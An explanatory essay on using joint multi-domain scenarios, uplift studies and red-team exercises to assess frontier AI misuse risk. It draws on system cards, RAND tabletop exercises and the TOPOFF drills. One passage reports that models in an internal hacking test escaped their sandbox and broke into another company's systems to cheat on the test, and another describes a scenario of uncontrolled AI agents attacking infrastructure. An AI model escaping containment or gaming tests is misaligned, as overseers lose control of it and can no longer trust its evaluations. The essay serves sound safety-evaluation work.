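# Joint multi-domain scenarios and red-team exercises for assessing AI systems

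## What is a joint multi-domain exercise, and why test an AI system with one?

A joint multi-domain exercise is a test in which specialists from several fields work through one fictional plan together. A domain is a field of expertise that testers usually assess by itself, such as biology, cybersecurity, finance or influence operations (organised efforts to manipulate what people believe). Organisers use these exercises to find out whether an AI system helps someone carry a plan from one domain into the next, or does so on its own. Armed forces, emergency services and financial regulators have run joint exercises for decades. AI developers mostly test one domain at a time, which may be a reasonable approach.

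### How developers divide the work

Before releasing a powerful model, the large developers run a dangerous capability assessment to try to establish whether it could help someone do grave harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls a skill "dangerous" only if it weakens a real obstacle on a believable route to harm. An assessor therefore has to name an actor, an outcome and an obstacle, and then assess the uplift, which is how much better that actor does with the AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have.

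Amazon's tests of its Nova models are a clear example of division by domain. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025) describes the work of four outside groups. ActiveFence, a content-safety firm, wrote more than 9,700 hostile prompts in areas such as hate speech, extremism and political misinformation. Deloitte, a consultancy, covered biology. Its evaluators asked the model 30 questions, scored the answers for accuracy and for usefulness to someone planning harm, and probed further when an answer worried them. The Gomes Group at Carnegie Mellon University covered chemistry and ran, among other things, 1,810 prompts about standard hazard ratings. Nemesys Insights, a risk consultancy, covered radiological and nuclear threats. Eight experts in two teams worked on two scenarios, building and refining plans over six hours. Amazon's own staff handled cybersecurity.

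Amazon does not describe any group passing its results to another. The results would also be hard to combine afterwards, because a graded answer about virology and a six-hour nuclear planning session share no common measure. The chemists came closest to testing across domains. Two of their tests examined what a user could assemble from separate pieces of help, and one of those dealt with purchasing. But chemists ran that test, and Amazon mentions nobody from banking or procurement.

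The tests of later Nova models grew larger but still treated each domain separately. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) covers three domains, each with its own threshold: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, and the automation of AI research. Nemesys reviewed the weapons results, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed the AI research results, and Amazon's security teams did the hands-on cyber testing. Half a year later, the weapons study had nearly 800 participants, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). In that study, the model improved the technical side of radiological attack planning. Amazon added filters in response, though the overall assessment remained below the threshold.

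Two system cards from September 2026 follow the same pattern of assessing domains separately. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate assessments for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran biology tests, and Irregular, a security company, ran hacking tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers chemical and biological weapons, autonomy and cyber in separate sections, and covers a test of automated influence campaigns in another chapter.

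Testing is divided by field for practical reasons. A virologist who can grade a laboratory protocol usually cannot grade an attack on a web browser, and a fixed set of questions in one field is easy to reuse on each new model. Safeguards are divided in the same way. Anthropic lifts its biology restrictions for vetted life scientists through one programme and was preparing a different one for security professionals. The drawback is that testers tend to find only the kinds of risk their categories cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria and found most of them near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had listed beforehand. The scores cover only written commitments, so actual practice may be better.

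### A supplier, some money, a parcel and a rumour

Suppose four people target a fictional laboratory supplier. The first breaks into its computer network, and the second uses what the first found to divert money. The third, who knows a little biology, uses the money to order a controlled material. The organisers of the exercise have replaced this material with a stand-in, a harmless substitute for a dangerous material, target or task. When the supplier grows suspicious, the fourth spreads false news that misleads the investigators and delays the response.

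The plan has four stages and three handoffs. A handoff is the point where the result of work in one domain becomes the input to work in another.

| Handoff | From | To | What passes across |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion (cybersecurity) | Diverted funds (finance) | Access to accounts |
| 2 | Diverted funds (finance) | Order for the stand-in (biology) | Money the buyer can spend |
| 3 | Order for the stand-in (biology) | False news (influence operations) | The date by which the response must stall |

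Handoffs are hard for people. The intruder, for example, does not know which of the accounts matter to a fraudster, and the buyer may not know how to tell a propagandist what needs hiding, or from whom. If one person working with an AI system replaces the four people, and the system gets that person across a handoff they could not have managed alone, its contribution is called bridging. Whether a test can detect bridging depends on how the testers set up the stages. A biology team that opens with "assume the money is already in the account" skips the second handoff. An end-to-end scenario runs from the first stage to the last without the testers supplying any such intermediate result.

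Organisers can stage the supplier story in several ways. One is a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion in which participants decide how to act as a fictional event unfolds. The staff who run it are called the control cell, or white cell. They play everyone who is not in the room, such as the bank's fraud desk or a local reporter, and decide whether each move succeeds. They also hand out injects, which are scripted pieces of news or evidence, such as a bank alert at ten o'clock and a rumour at eleven. The red team is the people or software assigned to act as the adversary. Afterwards, the organisers write an after-action report on what they found and what needs fixing.

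A tabletop exercise can also be about defence. In one that Anthropic describes, five biologists with doctorates were each paired with a specialist in using language models. The pairs had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease, and independent experts graded the plans.

The intrusion stage is well suited to testing on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence. Krishna and colleagues tested Nova 2.0 Lite on simulated company networks from the training service Hack The Box. They first let the model work alone, then gave it extra context where it had failed, and finally paired it with a human. Anthropic reports cyber range testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.

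An uplift study is more like a clinical trial. Some participants get the AI system, others get only the tools they would have had anyway, typically a web browser, and the researchers compare the two groups' results. CSIS cites one in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol compared with people who had only the internet.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

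With the supplier story in hand, organisers can set out to learn three quite different things.

Evaluators may want to know whether the AI system can do the work itself. To find out, they give the goal to an AI agent, a model that plans and acts through software tools over many steps, and watch how far it gets in a simulated environment. It is realistic to think an agent could succeed. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

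An exercise may instead test whether people can do the work with the AI system's help. The players are then human, and the result means little without a comparison group that lacks the system. The two kinds of test could give opposite answers for the same plan. An agent might stall at the bank's identity check, while a person using the same model gets past it with a phone call.

Or the organisers may want to know whether institutions can respond: whether the supplier calls the bank, whether the bank calls the police, and how long a health department spends investigating the rumour. Many useful exercises test this, but they assess the institutions. Only an exercise built around one of the other two questions assesses the AI system. The health department's task is the same whether a language model or a member of the control cell wrote the rumour, and a national tabletop exercise about an AI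 emergency may involve no working AI system.

The confusion matters because a single event can seem to test everything. When hackers, bankers, biologists and officials work through a dramatic scenario with a chatbot, some participants may conclude that the chatbot was dangerous when the exercise actually showed that the bank had an outdated phone number for the police.

### Would a joint test find anything that separate tests miss?

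The case against joint tests comes down to a little arithmetic. Take one person with one AI system. Let p₁ to p₄ be that person's chances of completing each of the four stages, and h₁ to h₃ the chances of getting across each handoff, each figure assuming that the steps before it have succeeded. If there is only one route to the goal, the chance that the whole plan works is

p₁ × h₁ × p₂ × h₂ × p₃ × h₃ × p₄

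A product of probabilities can never be larger than its smallest factor. So if a biology test shows that p₃ is close to zero, the plan's chance of success is also close to zero, no matter how good the hacking and handoffs are. One good single-domain test is then enough, and evaluators don't need to bring specialists together for a joint exercise.

Developers already reason this way within a single domain. OpenAI assumes that hands-on laboratory skill is a main bottleneck for novices working with known biological threats, so it focuses its tests on laboratory troubleshooting. CSIS cites evidence that this bottleneck was real recently. In a trial with 153 participants in a physical laboratory, AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to the completion of a multistage task.

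The arithmetic is sound, but it needs more information than a single-domain test usually provides, because each p depends on the person using the model as well as on the model. CSIS pictures every actor as standing on a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as money, training, equipment or contacts, while AI supplies some of the missing ones. A model that is hopeless at finance stops a biologist who knows nothing about moving money, but not a crooked accountant who needs help with everything except finance. Someone with enough savings can skip the theft.

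It is also getting harder to find stages at which models fail. GPT-6 Astra scored above the warning level on three of OpenAI's four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, after an adjustment that counts refusals as successes. OpenAI now treats the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, partly as a precaution, and as "Critical", the more serious rating, in cybersecurity. Materials, equipment and physical skill are still obstacles to many plans. But now that models have fewer weak domains, it is harder to rely on the argument that weakness in one domain makes the others safe.

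Small gains at each stage of a plan can multiply into a large gain overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a person's chance of success at each of the four stages from 0.5 to 0.8, and that the handoffs between stages always succeed. Each specialist sees a moderate improvement, perhaps one below the threshold for concern, but the chance of completing the whole plan rises from about 6 per cent to about 41 per cent. This effect alone does not call for a joint exercise, because anyone with comparable results from four separate tests could multiply them. The stronger reason for a joint exercise is to measure the handoffs (the h's), which single-domain tests miss because each begins and ends inside its own field. Scoring the handoffs is a research problem in its own right.

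So far, views on how large the h's are, and how much AI changes them, rest mostly on expert judgment rather than measurement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, reports as a common theme that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor". OpenAI's more specific threat model for cybersecurity includes users who combine individually permissible steps, across sessions, accounts and tools, into a harmful workflow. One of its disaster scenarios is an intrusion into the international financial system with losses in the billions. The cyber tests in the same document measure exploits, reverse engineering and long simulated attacks. They do not test whether the intruder could turn access into money, which is the first handoff in the supplier story.

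Anthropic comes closer to measuring whether a model can bridge domains. Its expert red-teamers rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where a 2 means, among other things, that it "fills gaps in adjacent domains", and the biologists' median score was 2. Reviewers also found the model very strong at logistics and at choosing scenarios, which are much of what is needed to connect the stages of a plan. But a score of 2 also covers saving an expert's time, so it doesn't isolate bridging. The experts came from biology, chemistry and related defence work, so these results don't show how well the model would connect those fields with finance.

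A joint test could also make a model look less dangerous than separate tests would. Anthropic's red-teamers noticed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, some of which were off by a factor of ten, while others carried them forward. Someone working across four domains lacks expertise in most of them, so a wrong figure from the intrusion would pass unchallenged into the fraud and then into the order. Four separate tests would each start from correct inputs, so together they might overstate the danger.

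## Which exercise formats exist, and what have AI exercises used so far?

Exercises differ mainly in how much the participants do. The US government's guidance for emergency planners, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), describes seven types. Participants talk in four of them (seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games) and respond in real time in the other three (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises), for instance by staffing a command post or sending out crews.

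| Type | What participants do | The supplier story in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations about plans and rules | A bank's fraud chief explains how a payment freeze works |
| Workshop | Write something together | The supplier, the bank and the police draft a shared procedure |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a scenario with a facilitator | The same people discuss what each would do after the first bank alert |
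| Game | Make decisions under rules and see what follows | One team plans the theft while another protects the supplier |
| Drill | Practise a single task in one organisation | Bank staff freeze a test account |
| Functional exercise | Manage a crisis in real time, usually with simulated movements of people and equipment | The bank, the police and the health department respond to a stream of alerts |
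| Full-scale exercise | Send real people and equipment to a site | Investigators search a mock warehouse for the stand-in |

The later formats can build on the earlier ones, as a full-scale exercise often tests plans that people first wrote in a workshop and then improved in smaller exercises. Planners need not use every format. Each format can also vary. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Exercise Descriptions* distinguishes a basic tabletop, where the scenario stays fixed while people discuss it, from a more advanced one, where scripted messages keep changing the situation and the players' decisions affect what comes next.

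All seven types exist to prepare responders, so testing an AI system with them requires adapting them. A drill is the closest match to how developers test models now. It isolates one skill and measures the result against a standard, much as a set of virology questions does.

In more elaborate exercises, the control cell usually works from a master scenario events list, a timetable of injects that keeps play within set limits. This suits hospitals and police forces, which need practice with the late stages of a crisis however the early ones went, but it can spoil a test of an AI system. Suppose the intruder never works out which accounts matter, but the list schedules the money transfer for eleven o'clock. The transfer goes ahead anyway, so the control cell, rather than the intruder, has carried the plan across the first handoff.

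### One turn, played three ways

Two exercises on the same rung can still differ in who may propose an action and who decides whether it succeeds. Wargamers call the second job adjudication. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2017 *Wargaming Handbook* distinguishes rigid adjudication, which follows fixed rules and data, from free adjudication, which relies on an umpire's professional judgment. In a semi-rigid game the umpire can overrule the rules, and in a consensual one the players and umpires decide together. Tables of rules work well for artillery, but the supplier story has none, so its umpires would have to rely mostly on judgment.

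In a **seminar game**, a facilitator describes the situation to a small group of experts, who argue about what to do and then commit to a decision. An umpire tells them what happened as a result, and the next turn starts from there. The handbook quotes Rex Brynen, a professor at McGill University, who insists on separating seminar games from structured discussions that have no adversary and in which actions have no later effects.

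In the supplier story, the facilitator might begin with the intruder already inside the network. The fraud specialist asks who approves payments, and the hacker admits she would not have thought to check. Within ten minutes the group has learned something about what must pass across the first handoff. A seminar game is an easy way to map handoffs. However, the group has also solved the problem for the imagined lone attacker, who would have no fraud specialist to ask. It is also very easy to say "then we move the money" when nobody has to do it.

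**Matrix game.** Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, credits this format to the game designer Chris Engle. A turn goes like this:

1. A player proposes an action and gives several specific reasons why it would work.
2. The other players give reasons why it would fail.
3. After a short discussion, the umpire sets a probability of success.
4. Someone rolls dice.
5. The outcome becomes part of the story, and the next team takes its turn.

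Several rounds fit into two or three hours, according to Domaingue, in *Use Matrix Games in Training*.

Suppose the attackers' player claims that the diverted money will reach someone who can spend it on the order. She argues that the supplier checks its books slowly, the sum is unremarkable, and the AI system can explain whatever she does not understand about payments. The bank's player objects that the bank examines unfamiliar payees and that the system's advice would be too general to help. The umpire sets the chance of success at 40 per cent, and the dice roll fails.

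The organisers now have a written record of what people think the AI system contributes at that handoff, and an objection from someone who knows banking. They could turn both into questions for a real test, but they have not measured the system's contribution. If the umpire had set 20 per cent for a player without the AI system, the doubling to 40 would reflect the umpire's beliefs about the system.

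Rolling dice also loses useful evidence. If every stage succeeds and each handoff has a 50 per cent chance, only one play in four reaches the third handoff, because the first two must both succeed (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). Organisers who are interested in the false news should record the odds and arguments at each handoff, then continue as though the roll had succeeded.

In **free play**, the attackers and defenders sit in separate rooms, and no script fixes what happens next. Each turn, both teams send their intended moves to the control cell, which rules on how the moves interact and tells each team only what it would plausibly have noticed. Free play can also run on working software. In Locked Shields, an international cyber-defence exercise, a simulated network determines many outcomes that an umpire would otherwise decide.

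In free play, the players may soon depart from the supplier story. The attackers might skip the theft and pay with savings, or spread the rumour first to distract the supplier during the break-in. The bank might freeze the account within an hour, leaving the biologist and the propagandist with nothing to do. Organisers can learn about unscripted routes and the consequences of bad timing, but they may learn nothing about the second and third handoffs. Two runs will be hard to compare, since the players may have faced different problems.

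The results of an exercise depend heavily on its umpires. Turnitsa points out that free adjudication can handle situations no rule-writer foresaw, but it is slow, takes a lot of staff work and leaves room for the umpires' biases. The *Wargaming Handbook* warns that controllers can become a "dominant player". It also warns against nudging results towards the average, because this can hide a plan's vulnerability to bad luck. If the scenario involves an AI system, an umpire's faith in models, or scepticism about them, may also decide whether the attackers succeed. Having the attackers use the model and show the umpire its output avoids this.

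### What the AI exercises have looked like

RAND, a US research organisation, runs an exercise series called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence). AGI has no agreed definition, but it roughly means AI that can match people at every intellectual task. RAND had used the "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to information warfare in *Strategic Information Warfare*.

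*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which 10 to 16 people play members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a security crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players need no preparation.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions, and the players discuss what to recommend. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. The facilitator then asks the players what they now think of their first answers. A notetaker records the judgments the discussion depended on, the capabilities people wished they had, and the plans they found were missing.

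The Robot Insurgency team ran its scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin disables or hijacks vehicles, drones, robots and utilities across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and are spreading around the world.

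Before that news arrived, the players could not agree on a response, because their options depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they would treat it as an act of war and try to pre-empt a move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they would need China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could hardly do both. They did find some steps worth taking either way, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

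How much weight these results deserve depends partly on who took part. Smith and colleagues list 50 participants across the four sessions, including 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In the third session, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. All the players in the fourth were current or former officials. The list of gaps in US preparedness therefore comes from both people who would have to fill them and people who study the subject.

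RAND's biological scenario had more sessions. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten exercises with 119 participants, a mix of senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, and a pandemic follows while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Participants gave top priority to better disease surveillance and early warning. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular hostile groups, and how to protect security without holding back science and commerce.

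*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers another scenario in the series. Girven, a co-author of the Viral Uplift report, has named Cyber Surprise among the scenarios due for an after-action report.

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, have since used the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, holding one session in each country with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisis over FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer has government backing. Criminals use it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, the government can put pressure on the developer, though this means turning on a company it has publicly supported.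 In the second turn, the government loses this option when a rival model appears that is equally capable, has few safeguards and is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it.

The officials spent much of their time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary policing problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold in advance. They also had no baseline assessment of which public systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first.

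The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, ran an exercise with a more varied group at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the three-move exercise, which had 14 participants from AI, biotechnology, international security and public health. In the scenario, an extremist group poses as a biotechnology startup to get supplies and uses AI tools to engineer a virus. The players first see an unexplained outbreak in 13 countries, and in the second move they learn who caused it. The third move takes place a year later, when more than 60 million people have died. The players then act as an international commission that must recommend ways to prevent a repeat.

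The commission most favoured managed access, which requires people to show a legitimate purpose before using the most powerful biological design tools. The players thought it moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to hold back research if done properly. They were less sure that screening built into the tools would be feasible, and one participant said current versions "aren't very good".

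Most AI exercises so far have used the simpler formats. Smith and colleagues call their sessions tabletop exercises, but by Brynen's standard they seem closer to structured discussions than to seminar games. The scenario writers prepare both turns beforehand, so the rogue agents spread in the second turn regardless of what the players recommended in the first.

### Can such an exercise show that a model is dangerous?

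A scenario exercise cannot show what an AI is able to do, because its writers decide that beforehand. The agents in Robot Insurgency seize factories because the writers scripted it, and FlowGPT is fictional. In the Munich exercise, players learned in the second move that investigators had confirmed that the extremists had used AI tools.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the problem precise. Let H be the claim that a current model could do what the scenario describes, and let E be everything that happened in the exercise. Then

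P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The left side is the odds on H after the exercise, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the probability of what happened in the exercise if H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. The players in Robot Insurgency would have heard the same briefing and had the same argument about China in either case, so this fraction is 1 and the exercise doesn't change the odds.

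The Munich exercise is a partial exception, since the players also discussed whether the scenario was realistic. They concluded that it was, given current and expected tools, but some argued that laboratory access and hands-on skill remained real barriers. The players were well-qualified experts, so their opinion deserves some weight. But they could have given the same opinion in an interview, and they gave it during a scenario in which the attack had already succeeded.

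Participants elsewhere faced the same gap. In the sessions that Shamir and colleagues describe, officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model independently and had to rely on its developer's word. A main disagreement in Viral Uplift was whether AI fundamentally changes biological threats or merely makes existing ones somewhat worse. A good uplift study could have helped to settle that, but another ten tabletop exercises probably could not.

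The people who run these exercises can reasonably reply that they never set out to test a model. Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's effects are too uncertain for governments to deal with mainly through laws passed in advance, and that US policy will more likely develop in response to crises. Games suit this problem because people do not yet know which factors matter most. On this view, an exercise succeeds if it exposes a decision that nobody is ready to make. For example, the fictional FlowGPT scenario exposed a real gap in Europe, which has no crisis threshold.

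Games can also bring out things that people know but have not said. The *Wargaming Handbook* describes a wargame that FMC Corporation, an American maker of armoured vehicles, commissioned about merging with part of General Dynamics. The players kept finding that a different partner would be better. FMC's forceful head made them replay the game several times with new assumptions, but the result did not change. He asked why nobody had told him that his plan was so bad, and an employee said it was because the plan had been his idea.

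Defenders also say that exercises uncover routes to harm that nobody had considered, but this is harder to accept for the formats used so far. If the organisers write the attack and the players only respond to it, a new route is more likely to come from the organisers. The Munich group did better than most because its members looked back along the whole attack for places to interrupt it. They suggested monitoring supply chains and financial transactions, and identified the step from a digital design to physical materials as crucial. These are close to handoffs, and a test of biological knowledge alone would miss the payments. A matrix game or free play, with someone playing the attacker, should uncover more.

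Games can sometimes provide evidence about capability. On the morning Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US Joint Staff asked Mark Herman, who had designed the commercial board game *Gulf Strike*, for a wargame of the crisis. He had a version running by that afternoon. Planners later played it with real information about the forces on each side. In the game, the war lasted two turns, with almost no American losses. This result contradicted the Army's own analysts and was much closer to what happened. The real data about the forces was crucial, and an AI exercise would need something equivalent, either measured results from a model or the model itself.

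Some studies have used working models. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help people with cyberattacks, but covered only that domain. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent played China. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise also used a working model, but the task was limited to biology. To test bridging in the supplier story, organisers would have to give a working model to a player who knows only one of the four domains. Specialists from the other three could then judge what the player and model produced at each handoff, without helping them.

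## What did the TOPOFF and National Level Exercises show about running one scenario across many agencies?

In 1998 a US Senate committee complained that few senior officials had ever fully participated in exercises for a terrorist attack, and Congress ordered one that would include them, called TOPOFF (short for "top officials"). According to the Congressional Research Service, TOPOFF became a series of four full-scale exercises and was then replaced by a permanent national programme. The exercises grew steadily from the first to the third.

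| Exercise | Simulated attacks | Participants | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPOFF 2000 (May 2000) | Plague in Denver; mustard gas in Portsmouth, New Hampshire | More than 6,500 | $3.5 million |
| TOPOFF 2 (May 2003) | Radiological bomb in Seattle; plague in Chicago | 8,500 | $16 million |
| TOPOFF 3 (April 2005) | Plague in New Jersey; mustard gas and explosives in Connecticut | More than 10,000 | $21.5 million |

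The three costs measure different things. The first is what Congress set aside, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nation to Test Its Response to Major Terrorist Attack*, and the second is a press estimate from CIDRAP News' *Multistate exercise tests response to biological, radiological attacks* (2003). The third is what one office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) spent, which leaves out a good deal. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of the Top Officials 3 Exercise* (2005) reports that Connecticut officials estimated their staff had put in 15,000 hours, worth about $1 million. The inspector general asked at least five federal agencies for their own costs, but only two could supply them. The simulated television news alone cost about $2.5 million.

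### Denver and Portsmouth, 2000

In the TOPOFF 2000 scenario, terrorists released pneumonic plague at Denver's performing arts centre on 17 May. Symptoms take two or three days to appear, so the exercise began on 20 May, when patients started to fill the hospitals. The same day, a van exploded at a dock in Portsmouth and spread mustard gas. The exercise ended on 24 May.

In *Lessons Learned from a Full-Scale Bioterrorism Exercise*, two Colorado health officials, Hoffman and Norton (2000), describe how quickly the simulated epidemic overwhelmed their response. Reported cases rose from 783 at the end of the first day to 3,700 at the end of the third, with 950 deaths. Hospitals had no room to isolate patients, and the health department had too few people to trace contacts, so the state ordered everyone in metropolitan Denver to stay at home. This created a new problem, because two million people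 would need food within days. Officials made many of their decisions on crowded conference calls. Meeting in person would have been better, but each agency seemed most comfortable in its own command centre.

Hoffman and Norton thought the lines of authority were clear, but Henderson, Inglesby and colleagues (2001), in *A Plague on Your City*, found leadership and decision-making in the Denver exercise problematic, with uncertainty about who was in charge. They also noticed that controllers gave decision-makers some data that would not have been readily available in a real epidemic.

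In Portsmouth, agencies had trouble working together. The National Response Team is a group of 16 federal agencies that plan for spills of hazardous substances. Its *Exercise TOPOFF 2000 and National Capital Region (NCR) After-Action Report* (2001) describes how the Coast Guard asked the Defense Department for a specialist Marine unit. The president then declared an emergency, which put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of dealing with the consequences. The Defense Department refused the request because it had not come through FEMA, which delayed the unit's deployment by almost 24 hours. Elsewhere, federal teams cordoned off their work areas to keep colleagues out.

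### Seattle and Chicago, 2003

TOPOFF 2 ran for five days and involved 64 hospitals in the Chicago area. The Department of Homeland Security's *Top Officials (TOPOFF) Exercise Series* (2003) reports that staff often copied figures onto a form by hand and faxed it to a collection point, where others tallied the figures on a second form before someone typed them into a computer. Faxing all the hospitals could take two hours, and at one site the telephones failed so badly that three amateur radio operators were needed.

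In Seattle, several agencies measured radiation separately, and many officials did not understand that a computer forecast of the plume loses its value once real measurements arrive. Rescue teams were unsure for hours where they could safely travel, according to *Report Weak Response to Terror Drill* (2003).

The exercise ended too early to test one of its subjects. By the last day, far fewer than half of the infected people had gone to a hospital.

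### Simultaneous attacks are not a chain

One way to test whether two incidents form a causal chain is to ask whether the second would still happen without the first. The van in Portsmouth would still have exploded without the Denver plague. In the 2003 exercise, the attacks in Chicago and Seattle had a common cause, because one fictional terrorist group carried out both, but no money, access or material passed from Chicago to Seattle.

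The closest thing to a link was a computer attack. Players in Seattle learned that a cyber event the week before had affected the states' communications (University of Washington School of Public Health, 2003). The attack made the response harder, but the bombers didn't need it, so it doesn't show whether a hacker could have helped them.

In a chain, the second stage should be much less likely to work if the first fails. The TOPOFF scripts fixed every attack in advance, which amounts to giving every stage and handoff in the attackers' plan a probability of 1. If the supplier story followed this pattern, a hacker would break into the supplier on the same morning that a rumour spread about another company. The exercise would keep the police busy, but it wouldn't show whether the intruder could turn access into money.

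Simulating parallel incidents is a good way to test whether responders can handle the load. The federal government had only one deployable Domestic Emergency Support Team, a group of experts who help the FBI at the site of an attack with weapons of mass destruction, but it needed two because the exercise involved attacks in two cities at once. An exercise with one attack would probably not have revealed this shortage.

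Each incident also contained real chains of cause and effect, but these were in the response. A full hospital led to a quarantine order, which led to a food problem. The Coast Guard's refused request and the hand-copied hospital figures were also failed or fragile handoffs, and they show that information can get lost between organisations even when everyone wants it to arrive. An attacker's handoffs may be harder because the bank is trying to stop the money, or easier because one person with an AI system doesn't have to coordinate with other agencies.

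The planners of TOPOFF 3 came closer to modelling an attacker. They added 30 days of intelligence play before the attacks, against an opponent called the Universal Adversary, a collection of data about a fictional terrorist network that included photographs and driving licence numbers. Intelligence analysts identified acts that they could have prevented, but the planners had deliberately played down prevention, and the attacks went ahead. That is understandable when 10,000 people are waiting to respond, but an AI test run this way would not show whether the defenders could have stopped the attack.

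### Warnings, scripts and artificial rules

TOPOFF 2000 was officially a "no-notice" exercise. The Department of Justice announced a ten-day window but withheld the exact dates (*Justice Department, Federal Emergency Management Agency to Conduct Domestic Counterterrorism Exercises*, 2000). But Hoffman and Norton had heard the probable weekend and the possible diseases, and about eight weeks ahead they began recruiting 25 people to response teams and fitting out a command centre. Portsmouth's fire department arranged help in advance from more than 40 sources, according to American City & County's *Drill tests response to terrorism*.

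The organisers of TOPOFF 2 dropped the secrecy and took participants through the scenario in seminars first. Participants said this helped them prepare and build relationships, but knowing the scenario also changed how they behaved. *Simulated Bio-Attacks, "Dirty Nukes" Hit Today* (2003) contrasts rescuers in the 2000 exercise, who unknowingly carried the simulated plague home, with people who know that a drill involves plague and arrive in protective suits.

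People perform better when warned, so a failure after a warning is stronger evidence than a success. Officials who knew that a radiological bomb was coming and still struggled to map the contamination would probably not have done better if surprised. Chicago's success in distributing antibiotics is harder to interpret because the warning may have helped.

Smaller artificial rules matter as well. In 2000, emergency crews drove without lights or sirens and obeyed traffic laws. The presidential declaration came faster than the planners expected, so the National Response Team had little chance to practise its role before a declaration. Its members did not get the alert they should have, and controllers had to prompt it. In TOPOFF 3, federal field offices opened days earlier than they would have in reality, and state planners said the attacks were too small to justify the military help the scenario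 brought in.

### What an AI exercise should copy, and what it must change

The best feature to copy is the use of real participants. Real hospitals took part in TOPOFF 2 using real fax machines, and their staff copied out a form twice, a detail that a scenario writer probably would not have invented. In the supplier scenario, a bank's own fraud staff should decide whether the payment goes through.

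Simulated news is also worth copying. The National Response Team credited the mock broadcasts with keeping pressure on the players, and agencies often learned of events from them before any official notice arrived. TOPOFF's evaluation method is worth copying as well. Evaluators recorded what people did, reconstructed the order of events, and only then asked why things had happened. In an AI exercise, they would also need to record the player's questions to the model, the model's answers, and whatever the player took into the next stage. Evaluators need proper training for this, but some of the more than 650 at TOPOFF 4 in 2007 got only a shortened session the day before.

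The main change is to run the scenario end to end and let the attackers fail, even if the intruder passes on only a list of useless accounts. If the control cell steps in to keep play going, evaluators should score the later stages separately. The responders must also be free to stop the plan. The person playing the attacker shouldn't get eight weeks' warning, because if a biologist spends that time reading about bank transfers, the exercise is no longer a good test of whether the model can supply that knowledge.

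### The National Level Exercises

The National Level Exercise, a single large exercise held each year, succeeded TOPOFF and required the heads of the relevant federal agencies or their deputies to take part. Planners based each one on one of 15 standard scenarios, such as a major earthquake or a nerve gas attack. According to GantNews, these exercises ran from 2009 to 2012, when the programme moved on to Capstone Exercises. Attendance remained a problem despite the requirement. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2011) reported that two federal agencies did not take part in the 2011 functional exercise, which dealt with a catastrophic earthquake.

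The 2012 exercise simulated a major cyberattack. FEMA's *National Level Exercise 2012 Private Sector Participant Guide* says its aims included defining what government and companies should each do under the national plan for cyber incidents, and testing how they would coordinate. President Obama discussed the decisions with his cabinet, according to Government Technology's *FEMA Brings Cybersecurity Testing to Your Desktop* (2012).

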